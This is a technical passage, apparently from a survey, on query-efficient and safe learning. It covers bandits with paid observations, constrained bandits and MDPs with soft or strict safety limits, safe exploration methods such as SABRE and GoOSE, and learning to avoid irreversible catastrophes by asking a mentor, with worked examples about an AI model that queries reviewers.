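The T^(2/3) rate goes back to Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*. In their model, an adversary sets the rewards of K actions over T rounds, and in each round the learner can observe as many actions as it likes at a price of c each. Their algorithm has a worst-case regret, including the price of observations, on the order of (cK ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T ln K), and they prove that only the logarithmic factors could be improved.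 For five actions, c = 1 and T = 100,000, this is about 4,720, ignoring constant factors.

The derivation with cn + T/√n comes from *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* by Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023). Their learner can query only the reward of the action it has just taken, and they assume that its average loss is no higher after it stops asking than while it was asking. They also prove a lower bound of order c^(1/3)·T^(2/3), although the proof as written needs more than six actions.

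The lower bound comes from the reward gap at which querying and choosing the wrong action lose the same amount. Telling apart two actions whose rewards differ by ε takes about 1/ε² answers, which together reduce reward by c/ε², while settling on the wrong action loses εT. These losses are equal at ε = (c/T)^(1/3). For T = 100,000 and c = 1, that gap is about 0.022, and the learner loses about 2,150 either way. It can lose less at larger gaps, which take fewer answers to detect, and at smaller gaps, where the wrong action gives up less reward.

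Tucker and colleagues write the loss while learning as C√n, so the best n depends on C. The table above takes C = 1, but in their experiments with separate actions they take C from the theory of the underlying algorithm. For five actions and δ = 0.05, C would be about 72, and the best n would rise from 1,357 to about 23,400, nearly a quarter of all requests. When they tested the fixed-n rule on records of news recommendations from Yahoo's front page, it did poorly because it requested more labels than it needed.

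Their adaptive rule did better on the same data. Under this rule, the learner asks only if the answer would reduce an upper bound on its remaining loss by more than c. If the loss per round is 1/√n after n answers, the 101st answer reduces it by about 0.0005. At c = 1, the learner should ask for that answer with 100,000 rounds to go, when it saves about 50, but not with 1,000 to go, when it saves about 0.5. In the Yahoo test, the rule earned as much reward as a regression model trained on all the data, even after its query costs were subtracted. Tucker and colleagues offer it as a heuristic and don't prove a regret bound for it in the linear setting.

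The price of a query can differ between actions. A reviewer can check a short factual answer quickly but may need an hour for a long derivation. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) let the learner find out about an expensive action by querying cheaper ones that resemble it. In one of their simulations, the total cost of their method hardly changed as the highest price rose, while the total cost of Tucker and colleagues' methods rose steadily. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the older methods assume a single price and Schur and colleagues set it to the highest one.

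### When a gap lets the questions stop

The T^(2/3) rate allows for differences as small as 0.022. The assistant's gap is 0.2, and a gap of that size can be settled once and for all. Tucker and colleagues consider an action with an unknown reward and an alternative whose reward the learner already knows. To decide with high probability which is better, the learner needs at most

8 ln(2T/δ) / Δ²

answers. With Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,040 for 100,000 requests and about 3,960 for ten million. The number of rounds matters only through the logarithm, which is there because the confidence range has to be right in every round.

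Whether those answers are worth getting depends on the cost per query, c. At c = 1 they cost at most 3,040, while using the wrong action throughout would lose 20,000. At c = 10 they could cost 30,400, so by this calculation picking either action without asking is better. The break-even gap is about 0.11 at c = 1 and 0.23 at c = 10. Tucker and colleagues use this break-even value in an algorithm that stops asking when no remaining gap could exceed it.

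For several actions, Schur and colleagues prove that the total cost of any method that does reasonably well on every problem must eventually grow at least as fast as

2σ² ln T · [ c/Δ² + Σ (Δₐ + c)/Δₐ² ]

The sum runs over the worse actions, Δₐ is how far action a falls short of the best, and σ² is the variance of the grades, which the proof assumes are normally distributed. The term c/Δ² is the cost of confirming the best action. If four styles each fall short of the fifth by 0.2, with c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the expression is about 835 for 100,000 requests and 1,170 for ten million. Questions account for about 86% of it and lost reward for the rest. Over the same range, a cost proportional to T^(2/3) would grow more than twentyfold.

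*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) gives algorithms for a designer who does not know whether there is a gap. Each of the K actions has its own d weights. If an adversary changes the weights, regret is on the order of (cKd)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). If the weights stay fixed and there is a gap Δ, regret for one of the algorithms grows only as ln T, with a query cost on the order of (cKd/Δ²)·ln T. With K = d = 5, c = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the two expressions are about 6,300 and 7,200 at 100,000 rounds, so the gap does not yet help. At ten million rounds they are about 135,700 and 10,100. The algorithms require the exact frequency of each situation, which the designer of a real assistant would not know.

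### When conditions change

A learner can stop asking only if the answers it has received remain true. If reviewers change their policy on citations, the assistant needs new grades to notice the change and more grades to find the new best style.

Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out what this does to a hard budget. They measure change by taking the largest shift in any action's expected reward from each round to the next and adding these up over the run. Call the total M. If one style drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and nothing else happens, M is 0.2, and five such drops at different times make M = 1. The regret is relative to the best action in each round, so the reference policy changes along with the rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is

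T · (KM/B)^(1/3)

With five styles and M = 1, this is about 17,100 for B = 1,000 and 10,800 for B = 4,000. Halving the regret now takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times under stable conditions.

A short calculation gives the same rate. Suppose the learner discards its answers and starts again every W rounds. Each stretch then has BW/T questions, so noise in the grades reduces reward by about √(KT/(BW)) per round, or T times that over the run. Changes in the rewards within stretches reduce it by up to about MW in total. Longer stretches shrink the first loss and increase the second. The two are equal at W = T·(K/B)^(1/3)/M^(2/3), where each is T·(KM/B)^(1/3). For B = 1,000 and M = 1, the learner would start again about every 17,100 requests and ask 171 questions each time.

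This calculation requires knowing M in advance, which a designer seldom does. Li and Li's algorithm avoids this by running copies of a standard bandit algorithm over stretches of many different lengths. Copies run over short stretches detect sudden changes, and those run over long stretches detect gradual drift. Each copy makes queries in about B/(2T) of its rounds, or one in 200 for B = 1,000, and starts with a batch of them. In rounds without a query, it picks actions in the proportions it used during that batch. The algorithm also compares the number of queries so far with a steady pace of B·t/T and adds more if the count falls too far behind.

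Confidence-budget matching has no such mechanism. It still works when the requests or the budget change but, like any width trigger, doesn't detect a change in the rewards. Random checks on one request in 500 would reveal the change only slowly. If the grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, a drop of 0.2 amounts to two standard errors after 25 answers. Collecting 25 answers takes about 12,500 requests, over which the assistant could lose 2,500 in reward.

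### Signs of a badly set budget

Using up the budget early can be harmless. Schur and colleagues prove that when there is one kind of situation and the rewards never change, a learner that gives up reward for each question does no worse by asking all its questions first and then repeating one action. It learns nothing from rounds without an answer, so it can move them to the end. Early use does harm when requests vary or conditions change. In the log, Q then reaches B while the widths for some kinds of request are still above half the gap, and they stay there for the rest of the run.

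Unused questions can mean that the threshold is too high, and confidence-budget matching can itself cause this. With the constants that Efroni and colleagues use for K separate actions, the learner stops asking about an action after about B/(16K) answers, not B/K. For five styles and 1,000 questions that is 13 answers each, so the assistant would use about 65 questions and leave 935. A designer can lower α and enforce the limit with a counter. But if every width is already below half the gap and conditions are stable, the assistant doesn't need the leftover questions.

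The learner can also use its budget on choices that do not affect the action. If two styles are equally good, the learner cannot distinguish the tie from a very small gap, however many grades it receives. Efroni and colleagues warn that it may waste its budget trying. Their rule limits this waste by capping the number of questions about each action.

A learner can waste questions even when one action is clearly better. Tucker and colleagues tested a learner that always took the most promising action, asked about it, and stopped asking only when that action's lower bound was above the upper bounds of all the others. This cost about as much as asking in every round, because the learner kept asking about the leading action when most of the remaining doubt was about the runner-up. Asking about whichever of the two had fewer answers largely solved the problem for large gaps, but for small gaps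 the learner also needed the break-even rule. The designer can look for such waste in the assistant's log by counting the questions for which every model in the confidence set already ranked the same reply first. If these make up most of Q and their answers do not help with later requests, a larger budget would mostly add more of them.

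## Asking about safety only near the limit

A safety question can be easier to settle than the question of which of two replies has the higher reward, because the learner only has to know whether a reply's cost is above or below the ceiling α. If the ceiling is 0.30 and a reply's cost is about 0.05, a rough estimate is enough, and more answers would refine it without changing the decision.

The confidence set works for costs as it does for rewards. The learner fits weights to the costs that the reviewer has reported and computes a half-width w for each reply. The cost then lies between the estimate minus w and the estimate plus w, with high probability. A reply is surely safe if the upper end of this range is at or below α, and surely unsafe if the lower end is above α. Otherwise it is undecided. Here are four candidate replies to one request, with α = 0.30 and known rewards:

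| Reply | Reward | Range of cost | Status | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Surely safe | No |
| B | 0.80 | 0.18 to 0.38 | Undecided | Yes |
| C | 0.90 | 0.45 to 0.65 | Surely unsafe | No |
| D | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Undecided | No |

Only reply B is worth asking about. Reply D has the widest range, and its estimate lies exactly on the limit, but the learner will not send D even if it is safe, because A is certainly safe and has a higher reward.

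*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) builds an algorithm on this rule for problems where the reward is easy to compute but the constraint is expensive to check. For example, a manufacturer can calculate the calories in a cookie recipe but has to run customer trials to find out whether 95% of people like it. The learner asks only about actions whose safety is undecided and whose reward is higher than that of the best surely safe action, and it stops when none are left.

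If rewards are uncertain too, the learner can ignore a reply whose safety is undecided only if that reply's highest possible reward is below the lowest possible reward of some reply that is certain to be safe.

The number of questions depends on how close an action is to the limit. In the earlier example with one feature and λ = β = 1, w is 1/√(1 + n) after n answers. If the estimate is exactly right, a reply that is 0.2 below the ceiling becomes surely safe after 24 answers. At a distance of 0.05 it takes 399 answers, and at 0.01 it takes 9,999. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for d features, the number of queries in the worst case is on the order of

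d / m²

where m is the distance between the limit and the action closest to it. For d = 5 and m = 0.05 this is 2,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better on the hardest problems. An action exactly on the limit would take infinitely many questions, so in practice the learner needs a tolerance, ε, at which it stops asking.

### Sending a reply before its safety is settled

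Once the learner stops asking, some replies are still undecided. Under a soft constraint, it may send them and count any excess over the limit, acting on the lower, optimistic end of the cost range. Under a strict constraint, it has to act on the upper end.

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the rewards are known and the reviewer grades the cost of the reply the assistant sends. Each reply is represented by a vector of length 1 in one of five perpendicular directions, and λ = β = 1. The assistant sends the reply with the highest reward among those whose optimistic cost is at most α, and asks the reviewer when w is greater than ε. In a round without a query, the true cost is at most 2w above the optimistic cost, so it exceeds α by at most 2ε.

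| Tolerance ε | Queries | Largest excess per unasked round | Bound on V over 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,995 | 0.10 | 10,190 |
| 0.025 | 7,995 | 0.05 | 5,390 |

Halving the excess takes four times as many queries, the same trade-off as between regret and a fixed budget. The bound on V falls by slightly less than half because it includes the rounds with queries, which add at most 385 in the first case and 785 in the second. If the assistant asked in all 100,000 rounds, with the five directions equally common, the bound would still be about 2,810. The last 92,000 questions would therefore reduce the bound by less than the 6,000 questions added between the first and second rows of the table.

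Regret is never positive in this example because the best safe reply always has an optimistic cost below the ceiling. The assistant therefore sends either that reply or one with at least as high a reward, and all the harm from its uncertainty appears in V.

The true violation can be far below the bound. If every unsafe reply exceeds the ceiling by more than 0.1 and ε = 0.05, an unsafe reply in a round without a query would contradict the bound on the excess. Only rounds with queries can then add to V, so V is at most 385.

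The figures in the table are too optimistic for two reasons. First, a fixed ε lets V grow in proportion to T, which a soft constraint does not allow, so the designer must choose a smaller ε for a longer run. If ε shrinks as T^(−1/3), both V and Q grow as T^(2/3). Second, β = 1 is again too small. The formula and settings used earlier give a β of about 4.6, which raises the number of queries from 1,995 to about 42,000. For ε = 0.025, the number of queries would exceed the number of requests.

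A pessimistic assistant sends only replies whose upper end is at or below α. V is zero as long as the confidence set is valid. But before the first answer, every estimate is 0 and every half-width is 1, so no reply qualifies. The assistant therefore needs at least one action it already knows is safe, such as passing the request to a person. Repeating that action doesn't help it learn about the others if the reviewer grades only what the assistant sends.

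Suppose the pessimistic assistant nevertheless gets the same 1,995 answers. It then rejects a safe reply only if the reply's true cost is above α − 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty of 0.1 reduces reward instead of safety. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the harm, and a small V is the wrong goal if the harm is irreversible.

### What soft and strict guarantees assume

Genalti and colleagues prove both a soft and a strict guarantee for the same problem, so their assumptions are easy to compare. The learner has K actions without features. In each round it picks a strategy, which gives each action a probability, and draws an action from it. It then observes that action's loss and costs without having to ask. An adversary can choose the losses, but the costs follow fixed distributions.

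For the soft constraint, the learner considers every strategy whose optimistic cost is within the limits, and it does not need to know a safe strategy in advance. Regret and V both grow at most as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. With K = 5 actions and T = 100,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 707. The regret bound is smaller if the best safe strategy has a low total loss.

For the strict constraint, the learner must start with a strategy that stays below every limit, and it must know what that strategy costs. It mixes this safe strategy with the one it would like to use. If the preferred strategy has an upper cost estimate u and the safe strategy has cost θ, the share of the safe strategy is

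(u − α) / (u − θ)

whenever u is above α, and zero otherwise. Suppose α = 0.1 and the assistant can pass requests to a person at a cost of θ = 0. At the start u = 1, so it passes on 90% of requests. Even if each of its own replies had a cost of 1, the expected cost would be only 0.1. When u falls to 0.2, it passes on half the requests, and when u reaches 0.1, it no longer has to pass on any.

How much regret this protection adds depends on the slack, s, which is how far the safe strategy stays below the ceiling. Earlier strict methods had regret on the order of √T/s, and Genalti and colleagues' algorithm matches this in the worst case. With s = 0.1, the factor 1/s raises the regret bound tenfold. Genalti and colleagues also prove that part of this factor is unavoidable when the safe strategy loses much more than the best one. A designer whose only safe fallback is very poor should therefore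 expect the learner to progress slowly under a strict limit.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives a soft guarantee for problems where each request has its own features. Its learner can use any online regression method, provided the true rewards and costs belong to the model class. In every round, the learner adds a cost penalty to the predicted loss. The penalty is zero if the estimated cost is within the limit. Otherwise it is the smallest penalty that brings the estimate back to the limit, up to a cap. The learner recomputes the penalty from its current estimates, so it cannot use past safe rounds to justify exceeding the limit now.

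The bound on V is on the order of √(KTρ), where ρ is again the regression's excess prediction loss, and the regret bound is larger by a factor of 1/s. With five candidate replies, ρ = 58 and s = 0.1, the bound is about 5,400 for V and 54,000 for regret, before constants. A regret of 54,000 over 100,000 requests would be more than half of all the reward available, so this guarantee is too weak to help the assistant at that size. The learner can start without knowing a safe policy, but it must know s, or some other bound on the penalty, because the cap is 2/s.

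Pandit and colleagues also bound how much regret a learner can cancel out by exceeding the ceiling. It can earn more than the best safe policy only in rounds where it exceeds the ceiling, and the gain is at most 1/s times the excess. With s = 0.1 and V = 100, such gains can cancel out at most 1,000 units of regret. In their tests, the learner chose controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building. Violations were 6 to 9 times lower than with methods that let safe rounds offset unsafe ones, and regret was lower or similar.

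The main version of their guarantee limits the average cost over all kinds of request, so a policy that is very safe on billing questions could meet it while being too risky on medical ones. A second version, with the same rates, applies the limit to each request separately.

In a decision process, an action can be unsafe because of where it leads. Deleting a backup may have zero cost at step 3 of an editing task but leave the assistant with no safe action at step 4. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an action as safe only if its own expected cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has a safe action. The paper's algorithm, SVAE, works backwards from the last step. It keeps an action as long as the action's optimistic cost is within the limit and every next state seen so far has an action left.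 SVAE assumes that some safe policy exists from the starting state, but it does not need to be given one.

If an unsafe action exceeds the ceiling by 0.1, a learner must try it on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 times before it can rule it out. Now suppose the action is harmless in itself but leads, one time in a hundred, to a state where the only action exceeds the ceiling by 0.1. The learner must visit that state about 100 times, which takes about 10,000 tries of the first action. Zuo and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple tree-shaped problems, any reliable learner that discovers danger only by running into it needs this many tries, up to constants.

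SVAE explores efficiently by using narrower confidence ranges for rewards when the observed rewards vary little. It ignores the observed variation in costs, because a small sample can miss rare costs. For example, if an action costs 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, it is unsafe under a ceiling of 0.02, but there is a 36% chance that the first 20 observed costs are all zero. A confidence range based on their variation could then be very narrow even though the action is unsafe.

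SVAE's bound on V over N episodes, without logarithmic factors, is

H√(SAN) + S²AH²

where S is now the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. If every action that breaks the cost limit exceeds it by at least some gap, the first term becomes SAH divided by that gap and no longer grows with N. Take a small editing task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, repeated for 5,000 episodes. The first term is about 8,900, or 4,000 if the gap is 0.2. But the second term is 160,000, while the whole run has only 100,000 steps. The guarantee becomes informative only for much longer runs.

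"Strict" can also describe the policy that a learner delivers at the end, as it does in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026). That policy's reward must be within ε of the best, and the paper compares two requirements on the policy's total cost per episode. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, the learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes. If it may not exceed the limit at all, the learner needs about SAH⁵/(ε²s²), where s is the slack in total cost. The ratio is H²/s², so with episodes of 20 steps and a slack of 2, allowing no excess takes about 100 times as many episodes.

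The learner may break the limit during those episodes, and Liu and colleagues let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones when they add up the violations. They also assume that the learner knows the cost of every action in every state, so only the effects of actions are uncertain. A system that had to ask a reviewer for the costs would need to ask more questions, which their count of episodes does not include.

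### Labels that say only safe or unsafe

The guarantees above rely on numerical costs, but a reviewer may only be able to label actions as safe or unsafe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) shows how to learn from such labels without ever taking an unsafe action. Its example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs or vacuum up its owner's belongings.

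The learner starts with a class of possible safety rules, each of which classifies every combination of state and action as safe or unsafe. It discards any rules that contradict the labels it receives. The region of disagreement consists of the states in which the remaining rules classify at least one action differently. A policy is certified if every remaining rule classifies all the policy's actions as safe.

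Suppose a reply becomes unsafe when it contains too much personal information, measured from 0 to 1, and the learner doesn't know the cutoff. The reviewer has labelled a reply at 0.2 safe and one at 0.8 unsafe, so the learner may send replies up to 0.2 but is uncertain about those between 0.2 and 0.8. These labels don't show how far either reply is from the cutoff, as a numerical cost could. But if the learner can choose which reply to ask about, each label can halve the uncertain interval, and six labels can reduce it from 0.6 to less than 0.01.

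Between episodes, the learner in this work can request a label for any action in any state it has already visited, without taking that action. This solves the problem of the pessimistic assistant, which could get no answers about replies it was not allowed to send. A reviewer could label unsent drafts in the same way.

Bennett and colleagues first consider the most obvious design. The robot pursues its ordinary goal until it reaches an uncertain state, then switches to a known safe policy, such as standing still, and asks for labels. Because it asks only about states it happens to reach, the region of disagreement may not shrink quickly. The robot's changing behaviour also makes the number of labels hard to bound.

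Their algorithm, SABRE, looks for uncertain states deliberately:

1. It determines which policies are certified by the labels so far.
2. Among these, it trains a policy to reach the region of disagreement as often as possible. The training reward is 1 in an uncertain state and 0 elsewhere.
3. It runs this policy for a batch of episodes and requests labels for the uncertain actions in the states it visited.
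4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times with the same set of certified policies, then returns to step 1 and certifies more.
5. At the end, it looks for the certified policy that earns the most actual reward.

SABRE updates the set of certified policies H times, once for each step in an episode. The first update identifies which first actions are safe, at least in the states the algorithm is likely to reach. It can then safely reach the states at the second step and learn about the actions there, and so on to the end of the episode.

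The bounds on labels and episodes use three measures of difficulty. The first, p, is the number of policies needed to cover the states that safe policies can reach. The second, v, is the VC dimension of the class of safety rules, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The third, k, describes how much nearly correct rules disagree. If the rules that are wrong on at most 1% of visited states together disagree about 5% of those states, the ratio is 5, and k is the largest ratio of this kind. Leaving out smaller factors, the bounds are

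labels ≤ A H² p k² v · ln(1/ε)

episodes ≤ H⁴ p k² v / ε + the episodes needed to train the policies

Here ε is how far the final policy's reward may fall short of the best safe policy's. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the bound on labels, while the first term in the bound on episodes grows tenfold. The bound on labels grows more slowly because each batch is large enough to halve the chance that its policy enters the region of disagreement, and the number of halvings needed to make that chance small enough grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

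In the test, each episode had 5 steps with 4 actions per step. One path gave a high reward but revealed little about safety. SABRE first took another path that gave a low reward but revealed more. After 7,000 episodes, averaged over five runs, it had requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered and had taken no unsafe action. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm reached a similar final reward sooner but took many unsafe actions while learning.

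SABRE's bound on reward applies only to the final policy. The learner may earn very little while it explores, as it did in this test, and the theorem does not limit its total regret. This may be acceptable for a robot that trains for a week and then works for years, but an assistant that serves users from its first day would give them poor replies while it explores.

The safety guarantee holds with certainty, but only if the class contains the true safety rule, the learner starts with a safe policy, and the labels contain no errors. A single wrong label makes the learner discard the true rule, and it may then certify dangerous policies. Two reviewers who disagree about a borderline reply would violate the third condition. In large neural networks, the region of disagreement is as impractical to compute as the exact width, so designers may need to have the learner ask about unfamiliar situations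 instead.

### Learning about safety on the way to a goal

SABRE tries to determine the safety of everything a safe policy could reach, which can waste questions when the goal requires only a small part of the space. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) use the goal to choose what to investigate. Their method, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), is an addition to an existing optimizer that does not account for safety.

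GoOSE keeps two sets of decisions. The pessimistic set contains those that are safe with high probability and that the system can reach and leave safely. The optimistic set contains those that could still turn out to be safe. The optimizer proposes a decision from the optimistic set. If the decision is also in the pessimistic set, the system carries it out. If not, GoOSE measures the safety of decisions from the pessimistic set that could show whether the proposal is safe. It continues until it can certify the proposal or drop it and request another.

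The method assumes that safety changes smoothly, so a measurement at one point can show that nearby points are safe. Suppose a rover's safety margin at its present position is at least 6, and the margin can fall by at most 2 per metre. Every position within 3 metres is then safe. The rover can take new measurements at the edge of that area to extend it. The method has to start with some decisions that are known to be safe, and the designer has to know how quickly safety can change.

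Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every decision the system carries out is safe. They also bound the number of safety measurements. This bound grows with the number of decisions the system can safely reach and with 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy of the safety estimates. Apart from those measurements, the system keeps the optimizer's regret guarantee. Regret is relative to the best decision the system can safely reach. The system may never find a better safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one, and the regret does not include that loss.

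They tested the method on maps of Mars, in 64 tasks at 16 sites. In each task, a simulated rover had to find a path to a target without crossing slopes steeper than 25 degrees. The table gives results relative to an older method that explores the safe area without regard to the target. SEO, another earlier method, takes account of the target but is not guaranteed to find a path.

| | GoOSE | SEO |
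|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but the rover travelled far less with SEO. The rover took the measurements with its own sensors at places it already knew to be safe, so no person had to answer. The experiments replaced the theorem's confidence widths with smaller ones that work well in practice, so the proof does not cover these exact settings.

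Limiting questions to safe actions can mean asking more of them. Lindner and colleagues tested this with 10 actions evenly spaced along a line, where those below 0.25 were safe. A learner that tried only actions it was sure were safe needed many more samples to find the best one than a learner that could also test unsafe actions. In their other experiments, the safe actions were not all connected, and the cautious learner got stuck. They allow unsafe tests because their learner works in a simulator, and only the action it finally recommends has to be safe.

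Their algorithm, ACOL, spreads each batch of queries to reduce the largest uncertainty among the actions that still matter. In one experiment, they added features that were irrelevant to the choice between the best safe action and a slightly better but unsafe one. As the number of features grew, methods that reduced uncertainty about all actions needed more queries, while ACOL needed about the same number.

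They also applied it to a simulated car. The reward was how well the car kept to a target speed, and the constraint represented people's views of acceptable driving, such as keeping a distance from other cars. The learner had to choose one of several ready-made controllers, and each query returned a yes-or-no answer on whether a controller was acceptable. The learner treats these answers as samples from an unknown probability, which allows for different answers to the same question. Learning the limit from comparisons between drives would require a different model of the answers.

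ACOL needed about 100,000 queries to find the right controller with confidence ranges from the theory, while a related method needed about 1,000 with narrower ranges chosen by hand. The related method still found the right controller in the experiments as long as the ranges were not too narrow, but it no longer had a guarantee. This difference in queries is a practical obstacle to all methods that rely on confidence ranges. A designer with a few hundred hours of reviewers' time will probably have to use the narrower ranges and check separately, on cases with known answers, that the actions the method classifies as surely safe really are safe.

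The same experiments show an advantage of learning a limit separately from the reward. Lindner and colleagues compared a limit with a penalty subtracted from the reward. When the task changed from keeping a speed to pulling over, the old penalty was too strong and the car did not pull over. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalty was too weak and the car tried to drive between them. With a limit, the car handled both situations without any adjustment. Answers about a limit can therefore remain useful when the goal changes, so counting queries for a single task understates their value.

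### What each theorem bounds

The results differ in which of the three quantities they bound. "Final only" means the theorem bounds the reward lost by the final policy or action, but not the reward lost while learning.

| Result | Regret | Violation while learning | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genalti and colleagues, soft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genalti and colleagues, strict | Yes | None, with high probability | No |
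| Pandit and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| SVAE, Zuo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Only with cancellation | No |
| SABRE, Bennett and colleagues | Final only | None | Yes |
| GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues | Yes, if the optimizer has a bound | None, with high probability | Yes, for sensor measurements |
| ACOL, Lindner and colleagues | Final only | No | Yes |

In the rows without a query bound, the learner either knows the costs or sees them after every action. To use one of those methods with a reviewer, a designer would need the reviewer to label every round. GoOSE is the only method in the table that can control all three quantities, and it does so under a strict constraint, with a known safe starting point and a smooth limit.

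None of these papers bounds regret, violation and queries together under a soft constraint. The table covers only a small part of the literature, so another paper may well do this.

A simple argument suggests what it could look like, at least for linear models. Suppose that each query returns both a reward and a cost for the reply sent. The learner considers every reply whose optimistic cost is within the limit and sends the one with the highest optimistic reward. It asks whenever either half-width exceeds ε. The best safe reply is always among the candidates, so in each round without a query the learner loses at most 2ε in reward and exceeds the limit by at most 2ε. The determinant argument for width triggers bounds the number of queries on the order of dβ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. All three bounds depend on the same ε, so the designer can calculate which bounds on lost reward and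 excess cost a given number of queries would allow. With realistic values of β, however, the number of queries would be as discouraging as the 42,000 in the illustration.

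## Asking before a mistake that cannot be undone

A soft constraint limits the total excess over a run, so a learner can satisfy it and still make a few very bad mistakes. That may be acceptable when replies are slightly too risky, but not when an assistant deletes the only copy of a client's records. Suppose we measure a reply's risk as its chance of causing such a loss, and set the ceiling at zero. A guarantee that keeps the total excess V at or below √T then allows about 316 over 100,000 rounds, and a reply that is certain to cause a loss adds only 1.

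Many of the methods described so far also learn by making mistakes. SVAE, for example, has to try an unsafe action many times before it can rule that action out, but a learner may not get a second try after an irreparable loss.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward in every later round and the other to low reward, and neither choice can be undone. Nothing the learner can observe beforehand distinguishes the two actions.

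Let the high reward be 1 and the low reward 0, and suppose the learner picks the first action with probability p. If the first action is ruinous, the learner loses p(T − 1) on average. If the second action is ruinous, it loses (1 − p)(T − 1) on average. The larger of these losses is at least half of T − 1, which is about 50,000 for T = 100,000. More careful exploration does not help, because the learner's first choice determines the outcome of the whole run.

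*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a variant in which one action earns a reward of 1 per round and the other leads to a trap with zero reward forever. Many standard algorithms occasionally try a random action, so, as Kosoy points out, they eventually enter every trap they encounter. If the learner picks the trap action in 0.5% of rounds, its chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 rounds is below 1%.

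Most regret theorems exclude irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some assume that the learner is reset at the start of each episode, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the learner with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, a learner trapped in a state where every action is equally bad performs perfectly. Methods with strict constraints avoid the problem by giving the learner a safe strategy at the start.

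Asking a mentor is another solution, because one demonstration is enough to solve Heaven or Hell. It is harder to determine how many demonstrations a learner needs when it never sees exactly the same situation twice.

### Multiplying the chances

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a model for this question in which a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. In each round, the learner sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. When asked, the mentor shows what it would do with this input, and the learner does the same. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs,

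μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. The rounds do not have to be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on there having been no earlier catastrophe.

The product falls quickly even when the risk per round is small. With a risk of 0.1% per round, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 693 rounds. The learner gets through 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and through 10,000 rounds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. The risks over those 10,000 rounds sum to only 10, while a soft guarantee of √T would allow 100. To have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds, the learner needs an average risk of about one in a million per round.

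Regret here is the mentor's product minus the learner's, so low regret does not make the learner safe if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's actions.

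### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, without further assumptions about the mentor's policy, any learner either keeps asking in a constant share of rounds or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor never causes one, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner knows all of them in advance.

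The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. The adversary chooses the correct action for each section independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The correct action carries no risk. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises steadily towards the middle.

Suppose there are 1,000 sections, and the risk from a wrong action peaks at 0.05% in the middle of each and averages 0.025%. If the learner has asked in only 100 sections, it has to guess in the other 900, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Over 100,000 rounds, the risks add up to about 11, so the learner has roughly a 1 in 75,000 chance of getting through the run, while the mentor is certain to get through.

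In this example, 1,000 questions would be enough, one for each section, or only 1% of the rounds. For the general result, the number of sections has to grow with T, faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. If there were as many sections as rounds, the risk in each would be so small that even a learner that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of getting through.

### Making mistakes rare and making them cheap

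The positive result needs two assumptions. The first, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that the learner can transfer what it has seen between similar inputs. Write π(x) for the mentor's action at input x. For any two inputs x and x′,

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. If the mentor took some action at x′, the learner can take the same action at x, and its risk increases by at most L times that distance. This assumption alone is not enough, since the sections in the negative result also satisfy it.

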